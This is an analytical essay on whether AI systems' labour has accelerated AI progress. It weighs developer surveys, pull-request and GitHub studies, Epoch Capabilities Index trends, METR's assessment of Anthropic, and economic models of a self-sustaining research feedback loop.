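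METR's first trial allows a rough check of the answers for March 2025, because it took place around then. Survey respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times, while developers in the trial worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed when using AI. If respondents overestimated by the same ratio for March 2026, the gain of 2 times they reported would correspond to a true gain of about 1.3 times. This correction is crude because it compares value with speed, and many respondents had little in common with the developers in the trial. It suggests, though, that the true gain could be well below the reported one and still be a large improvement on the year before.

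Staff at Anthropic reported larger gains. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a survey that METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. According to Kwa (2026), the median response was that AI multiplied output by 4 in March. In the same system card, Anthropic said that the acceleration fell "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress, because AI was speeding up the execution of engineering work more than research judgement.

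METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. If so, the figure of 4 is more comparable to the median of 3 in METR's speed question than to the 1.4 to 2 in its value questions. Cunningham and colleagues also use uplift reported by AI engineers, in their case to estimate how strongly better models feed back into research, so inflated answers would lead them to overestimate that feedback.

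Records of what people did with AI can replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. METR divided that estimate by the staff member's active time, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

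METR estimated that AI reduced the time needed for tasks by a factor of between 1.5 and 13, depending on the person. It treats this as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. In most of the 34 cases that METR checked, the judge's time estimates were longer than people's. In a sample of eight pull requests, three or four were work the person wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time. The staff member with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, which may have increased the number of tasks more than the value of the work.

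The transcripts also leave out the work people do without Claude Code. If a researcher spends four hours in meetings and four hours on coding that would have taken 16 hours without the tool, the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight. The gain is 4 times for the coding but 2.5 times for the whole day.

### What people produce

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but the main estimates use only the 564 developers active in at least three months.

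At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of any other changes at the company, so they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that, at the level of use reached by April 2026, AI raised the number of pull requests to 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Output rose about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

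Estimates of the average effect of adoption over the whole period range from 1.14 to 1.42 times, depending on the method. The two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI gave results that weren't statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Productive developers may use more AI because they have more work to do, which would make the gain from continued use look larger than it is.

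He and colleagues found that developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of this shows how much the extra code was worth, and some of the extra lines could simply be wordier code.

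Token use is a poor guide to how much more people produce. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's spending on Claude Code tokens grew about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests per developer grew 1.7-fold. Even if AI caused all of the growth in pull requests, each 10 per cent increase in spending raised them by less than 2 per cent on average.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, so quality probably didn't collapse, but these figures wouldn't show problems that take longer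 to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain.

Counting pull requests also doesn't show whether the code reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI through successive stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They added up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

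| What developers did each week | Combined effect of the three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a version is ready. They also found more new apps on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of apps in their first three months.

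The 30 per cent figure could understate the gain. If developers complete 2.5 times as many pull requests but publish only 1.3 times as many releases, each release probably contains more changes than before. The commit figure, on the other hand, overstates the effect on busy developers. Agents that work alongside people raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter. Some of the increase in commits may also come from enthusiasm unrelated to AI, since developers who adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, made 23 per cent more commits in the long run.

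Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete results to measure how much human work limits the gains from AI. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. But that figure comes from autocomplete tools of 2022, which only helped people write code. When they applied the same model to agents that work alongside people, it predicted much smaller gains in commits and pull requests than developers made. Agents can help with the later stages directly, so the bottleneck moves as AI improves.

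The two studies also differ on why gains grow over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rises as developers gain experience with AI, but the researchers couldn't separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete tool saw no such rise during months when its model didn't change. This is decent evidence that better models matter, though other things also changed at the end of 2025. If models explain most of the growth, AI companies should benefit almost as soon as they have a better one, but if experience matters more, they will have to wait for their staff to gain it.

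### From ordinary software to AI research

Researchers at AI companies could gain more than the developers in these studies. They can use new models before anyone else, and they use much more AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October, about 60 times the average at He and colleagues' company in April. Much of the code at AI companies is probably recent too. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects that began in 2022 or later, but by only 12 per cent in older projects, a gain that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

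AI research also avoids some of the bottlenecks of ordinary software. A researcher who needs a script to analyse an experiment can use it as soon as it works, without packaging it for customers or waiting for people to discover it. But faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, and coding is only part of a researcher's job.

Kwa uses the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic to estimate how much more research its staff produce. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest model, their research output then rises by a factor of

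$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor replacement, people must have become extremely fast at coding to produce 8 times as much, and they can spend the time they save on other things. If it's a good replacement, they will have moved more of their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the extra code. The estimate's stability is partly luck, since these effects cancel almost exactly when the increase in code is close to 7.4-fold.

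The estimate depends much more on what the extra code is worth. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 times. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy and fun, even when it adds little to their research. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

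The GitHub results are another reason for caution. Lines of code there increased 17.3-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would predict from this that developers' output rose more than fourfold, but their releases rose by 30 per cent. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, and Anthropic's engineers merge code into a shared codebase, which probably keeps out more of the useless code than a public website does. Even so, counting lines seems to be a bad way to estimate what people achieve.

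A gain in researchers' output would still speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress depends on compute as well. Kwa uses a rule that he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If compute stayed fixed and researchers produced 2.5 times as much, AI progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require them to produce about 3.5 times as much. Both figures rest on rough guesses about how progress responds to labour, and they assume that extra labour keeps helping at the same rate however scarce experiments become.

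Kwa thinks this probably explains why Anthropic reported a smaller acceleration than his own estimate for its researchers. But it doesn't fully explain the gap between the company's survey and its statement about progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold gain in researchers' output would make progress 2.1 times as fast, whereas Anthropic said its pace was well short of doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains or extra labour speeds up research less than the rule assumes. If the pace had risen by half, for example, the rule would imply that researchers were producing about 2.1 times as much as before, close to the top of the range in METR's survey.

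## Whether AI progress has sped up, and whether AI labour is the cause

AI progress sped up in 2024, when AI systems still did very little AI research. Public measures of progress have risen at about the same faster rate since then, even as OpenAI and Anthropic greatly increased their use of agents. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI labour, because a moderate effect would be too small for these measures to detect, and much of what agents worked on in 2026 probably came too late for the models measured. The best evidence that AI labour has already sped up progress comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it.

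### The change in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that set a new record score between December 2021 and December 2025. It compares one straight line through the scores with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date (90 per cent interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). The intervals don't overlap, so the speed-up is probably real, but progress could have become anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast.

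The date is less certain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024, just after that interval ends. The method may have put the date too early, because it fits the scores with two lines that have to meet, and if scores jump suddenly, such lines can only follow the jump by bending before it happens.

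A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), dropped that requirement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and tested how well each predicted the following months. Some of the curves kept getting steeper, and one was a pair of straight lines, one line for reasoning models and the other for all other models. The pair did best on three of the four measures, which were the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

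If AI labour were adding more to progress every year, the curve of AI progress over time should keep getting steeper. A switch to a better training method could instead produce one jump and then a new straight line, which is roughly what Epoch AI found. But some steepening curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the finding is only weak evidence against a growing contribution from AI labour.

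Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, using data up to 1 September 2026. When the first reasoning models came out, the two trend lines were already 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

| Models compared | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of any kind | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 |
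| Best model of any kind | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 |
| Best non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 |
| Best reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 |
| From o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 |
| From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 15.8 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to AI labour. Agents became far more capable and much more widely used in the second period, but the index rose only slightly faster than in the first. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicts 165.3 for the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, with a 90 per cent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra is therefore slightly above the trend, by an amount that chance could easily explain.

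### Why time horizons can't settle it

METR's time horizons seemed a natural way to check this result. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent.

In January 2026, METR reported that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about four weeks of progress at the 89-day pace. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated the doubling time at about four months. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, close to the date of the change in the ECI.

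In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives time horizons of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. He also mentions that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks about 100 hours by the end of 2026 is not unreasonable. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, so even this forecast could come true without progress speeding up again.

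METR couldn't confirm it with its current tasks anyway. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and results on a few tasks can move the estimate by many hours. The measure therefore became unreliable in the spring of 2026, just before OpenAI's agents began to run for longer than its people worked.

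### Causes that came before the agents

AI labour can't explain the acceleration of 2024. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until February 2025, and over the following months AI still slowed down the developers in METR's first trial. At OpenAI, agents' running time didn't pass people's working time until June 2026, about two years after the ECI began rising faster.

Matheus Popst makes a similar argument in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He doubts that AI sped up anyone at a laboratory before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025. He estimates that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding help made a difference to researchers.

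Epoch AI mentions several other changes in 2024: heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. They arrived within a few months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects using the dates alone.

The kinds of task that improved fastest fit this explanation. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI's fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

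Extra training compute is a weaker explanation for the acceleration, because it had grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020. Total spending on research may have mattered more. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive, according to the summary of their argument in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* If so, the acceleration came at least partly from laboratories spending more.

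Popst suspects that the speed-up is temporary, because laboratories are expanding methods that need a lot of compute to scale from a very low starting level. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the compute for a training run. A laboratory can increase it a hundredfold while only doubling the total. After that, reinforcement learning takes about half of the compute and can't grow much faster than the total.

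If Popst is right, AI labour could be contributing more even though the trend is steady. The gains from expanding reinforcement learning might have begun to shrink in 2026 as agents began to help more, so that the ECI still rose by 14 to 16 points a year. It would have risen at the same rate if neither had changed, so we can't tell from the ECI alone which happened.

The delay between research and release could also hide a contribution from AI labour. After an agent finds an improvement, researchers need to test it at larger scales and include it in a training run, which can take three months or more. The company then tests the finished model before releasing it. If the whole process takes six months, work from June 2026 reaches the public around December. Some improvements to the later stages of training arrive sooner, but most of the research behind Astra probably dates from before June,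 so its score is weak evidence about the period when OpenAI used agents most heavily.

### How fast algorithms improve

If AI labour speeds up research, the effect should appear in algorithmic efficiency before it appears in capability. Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate how much of a rise in capability the extra training compute explains, then attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, and both kinds of estimate include every error in measuring the other inputs.

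The published estimates differ a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite three of them:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) found that algorithmic efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.
- Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold growth a year when all stages of development count.
- Ho (2026) estimated tenfold growth a year, also for all stages.

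Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, gives about sixfold. By a narrower measure, the compute needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Some of this variation comes from measuring different things. An estimate that covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining should be higher than one for pretraining alone. Estimates also vary with model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the frontier.

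These estimates can't show whether algorithmic progress accelerated in 2026, because outsiders know too little about the training compute of recent models. At Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a rise of 14 points a year requires effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 8.6-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.7-fold if training compute grew fivefold, but 4.3-fold if training compute doubled. An outsider with the wrong compute figure could therefore miss a large acceleration or infer one that didn't happen.

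For the years before 2024, when scores rose 8.3 points a year, the same calculation implies that effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year. That is less than the fivefold annual growth usually assumed for training compute alone, so algorithms would have had to get worse. More likely, the compute of the best models grew more slowly in those years, or the slope of 6.5 is too steep for that period.

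### How large an effect the index could detect

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year without help from AI, and AI labour raises its growth rate by a fifth. Efficiency then grows by a factor of $3^{1.2}$, or about 3.7 a year. On the slope of 6.5, the ECI gains an extra

$$0.2 \times \ln 3 \times 6.5 \approx 1.4$$

points a year. For a laboratory, this would be a valuable improvement. On a chart of the ECI, it would be almost invisible.

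Epoch AI's own revisions are about as large. Between its analysis with data to December 2025 and the one from September 2026, o4-mini's score rose from 144.9 to 146.4 and GPT-5 mini's from 144.2 to 145.9. The models hadn't changed, but Epoch AI had new benchmark results, and the earlier analysis also included older models, which affects the fit.

The scatter of new models around the trend is larger still. In September 2026, the top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval was 5.5 points above the trend line. An extra 1.4 points a year would take almost four years to lift a typical record-setting model above that interval, even if the interval didn't widen. Several models in a row above the trend line would be useful evidence sooner, but probably not within a year.

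| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency without AI | Extra ECI points per year if the growth rate rises by a fifth | Extra points per year if the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 3× | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 6× | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 15.0 |

A doubling would be much easier to see. From a base of threefold growth, it would lift a typical record-setting model out of the interval in about nine months. The bottom row is hard to believe, because tenfold growth in efficiency would alone account for all 14 to 16 points that the index gains each year, which would mean that training compute contributed nothing.

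The index already rules out some larger claims, such as that the whole frontier began to progress twice as fast in early February 2026. In that case the best model in early September should have scored about 173, but Astra scored 167. Because models are released some time after the research behind them, this mostly shows that research hadn't doubled its pace by late 2025 or early 2026. Epoch AI's trend line predicts a score of about 170 for a record-setting model at the end of 2026, with an interval from 166 to 176. A score above 176 would be good evidence of a new acceleration, though not of its cause.

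### The case that nothing new has happened

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam sees no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will cause runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects each gain in capability to speed up research less than the one before, and further acceleration to take exponentially more compute and money.

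The public data support that last point if it refers to the period since 2024, but it would be wrong about the longer record, because both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could make progress noticeably faster while compute and staff keep growing, so Naam's 5 to 10 isn't an estimate of how much AI labour contributes today.

Naam also relies on OpenAI's data about its own research tasks. He reads the results as flat and argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. But OpenAI reported rising success rates in September and again in its figures for October, which came out after Naam wrote and make his reading harder to defend.

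His point about the length of the tasks is stronger. Even in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates can also be a misleading measure of ability over time, because the rate can stay flat if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. Nor would the rate show how fast AI itself is progressing, since agents can get better at research tasks long before research as a whole speeds up.

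### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in June 2026 that handing over more of AI development to AI was speeding up its work. Its test for whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress is much stricter. Neither a few fast months nor a doubling that came mostly from extra compute would pass. Claude Mythos Preview fell well short of the test in April, and Anthropic also found no such doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

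AI labour could make a large difference to algorithms and still fail this test. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because the ECI's scale is logarithmic, doubling the pace of progress would then require effective compute to grow 225-fold a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. AI labour that doubled the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, from threefold to ninefold a year, would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast.

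METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is the best evidence so far that AI labour has sped up AI progress. Noahpinion quotes METR's conclusion that the acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, and drew on other data that Anthropic hasn't released.

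If METR is right, AI labour had begun to affect the pace of progress well before agents at OpenAI ran for longer than people worked. That's possible, since Anthropic's use of AI may have grown earlier, and a modest number of agents could have helped a lot with tasks that held researchers up. But even if faster growth in training compute is ruled out, better training methods, more experiments and a larger staff are still possible causes. METR may have good reasons for giving these only a small role.

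The public ECI is a partial check. Anthropic's scores rose at about 9 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and at about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. So Anthropic's models did start to improve much faster in late 2025.

Some of this was catching up, however. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out, while Fable 5 set a new record. Anthropic's models had also improved quickly before, by about 17 points a year from June 2024 to February 2025, when few people think AI was speeding up research. A company's pace over six or nine months depends heavily on when it releases its best models.

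The frontier as a whole shows the same problem. The record rose at about 8 points a year between June and October 2025, 21 points a year from then until April 2026, and 14 or 15 from April to Astra's release in September. The single trend line of 14 points a year fits all three periods reasonably well, although the middle period viewed alone would look like a dramatic acceleration. The fastest stretch also ended before OpenAI's largest reported increase in agent use. The public data are consistent with either a real change starting in late 2025 or a recovery after a slow summer.

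Anthropic may have since reported a larger effect. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse writes that the company acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. That doesn't follow, because in June Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A lab could double its pace while people still direct all the work.

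If the pace of AI progress has doubled, the effect of AI labour might still not pass Anthropic's twofold test. Suppose METR's guess of 80 per cent for AI's share applies to the whole increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI labour would be making progress about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be, which is a very large effect but less than a doubling.

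METR's assessment led several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, to expect advanced AI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some are overreacting. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had already said enough about their internal pace to justify changing forecasts months earlier, and that forecasts shouldn't be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph. His criticism about the graph seems reasonable, but METR had access to evidence that Anthropic hasn't published, so its assessment adds to what the companies had already claimed.

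## Whether AI labour can drive its own growth

AI labour could in principle keep speeding up AI progress even if staff and compute stayed fixed. Better models would do more research, which would yield better algorithms and then still better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain it, but the estimate depends on a few very uncertain numbers, and some plausible changes to them would reverse the result.

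Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee an acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### How the loop can fade

If researchers double algorithmic efficiency, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that the next model gains 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, the laboratory does about 1.5 times as much research as before.

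By then, however, the laboratory has used up some of the easiest improvements. Tadepalli mentions two that researchers can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If the next doubling requires twice as much research, it will take about a third longer than the last one, even with the extra effort. If each ECI point instead raised research effort by 20 per cent, the laboratory would do 2.3 times as much research, and the next doubling would come sooner than the last.

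A standard model of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, makes this precise. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $R$ research effort. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to

$$g_A \propto R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps at any one time, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For $g_A$ to stay constant, research effort has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, therefore equals $g_A/g_R$, so they can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing either exponent.

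Now hold staff and compute fixed, so that research effort rises only because better algorithms produce more capable models. If $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to capability and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to algorithms, research effort is proportional to $A$ raised to the power $\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$. Substituting this into the formula for $g_A$ shows that growth speeds up as $A$ rises if

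$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5. The remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability, must then exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

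They estimated the actual response by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point.

### How well the estimate holds up

The fourfold uplift comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. This probably matters little, since a gap of 14 points would give 10 per cent and a gap of 18 would give 8. A fourfold uplift would reach the threshold only if the gap were as small as nine points.

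The size of the uplift matters more. A twofold uplift, the top of the range in METR's survey, gives about 4 per cent per point. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, even a true fourfold uplift would raise research effort by about 5 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge both problems, each of which makes the true response lower than 9 per cent.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If AI brought no uplift at the start, a twofold uplift after 12 points and a fourfold uplift after 16, the last four points would each have raised research effort by 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

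The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. The return to research multiplied by 6.5 is the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth rate of research effort. The condition therefore becomes

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{\text{growth rate of research effort}}{\text{ECI points per year from better algorithms}}$$

With threefold growth in both algorithms and research effort, the threshold is 1.10 / 7.1, or 15 per cent. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest of the published estimates, the threshold falls to 7 per cent and the conclusion reverses. But training compute would then contribute nothing to the index's rise. If training compute instead grew fivefold a year, it would account for about 10.5 of the roughly 15 points the index gains each year. Algorithms would add only 4.5, and the threshold would rise to 24 per cent.

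| Change to the calculation | Response needed per ECI point | Estimated response per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Twofold uplift instead of fourfold | 15% | 4% |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort | 15% | 5% |
| Uplift doubles over the last four points | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms add only 4.5 ECI points a year | 24% | 9% |

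Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response from spending. In their model, the response equals agents' share of research spending multiplied by γ, the exponent on capability in their formula for effective AI labour. Even if γ is 0.3, the top of their range, agents would have to account for more than half of research spending to reach the threshold. If agents account for 5 per cent, each ECI point raises research effort by at most 1.5 per cent.

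That is so far below 9 per cent that something must be wrong with at least one of the two methods. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their uplift, or laboratories may spend much more on agents than outsiders think. γ may also be out of date, or laboratories may have been slow to shift money to agents that would be worth it.

Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Whitfill and Cunningham's calibration, so their conclusion isn't independent support.

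A feedback loop too weak to sustain growth on its own can still have a large effect while staff and compute keep growing. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises research effort by 0.56 per cent. That extra effort improves algorithms again, and each round adds 0.56 times as much as the one before. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast. Threefold growth a year would rise to twelvefold and stay there. At 4 per cent per point, it would rise to about 4.6-fold.

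### What full automation would change

Most earlier work asked what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. In that case, if better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, research effort doubles too. The last two factors in the condition then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates whenever the return to research, usually written *r*, is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

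Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion would also reverse if they used the figure for language models, a return of 1.89 instead of 1. Their three factors would then multiply to 1.06 rather than 0.56, even without full automation.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They assume that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

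Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

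The estimates of *r* also have more basic problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. Compute was growing quickly during the same years, so some gains that look like the result of research may have depended on bigger training runs. That would make the estimates too high for a world with fixed compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Economists have mostly tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

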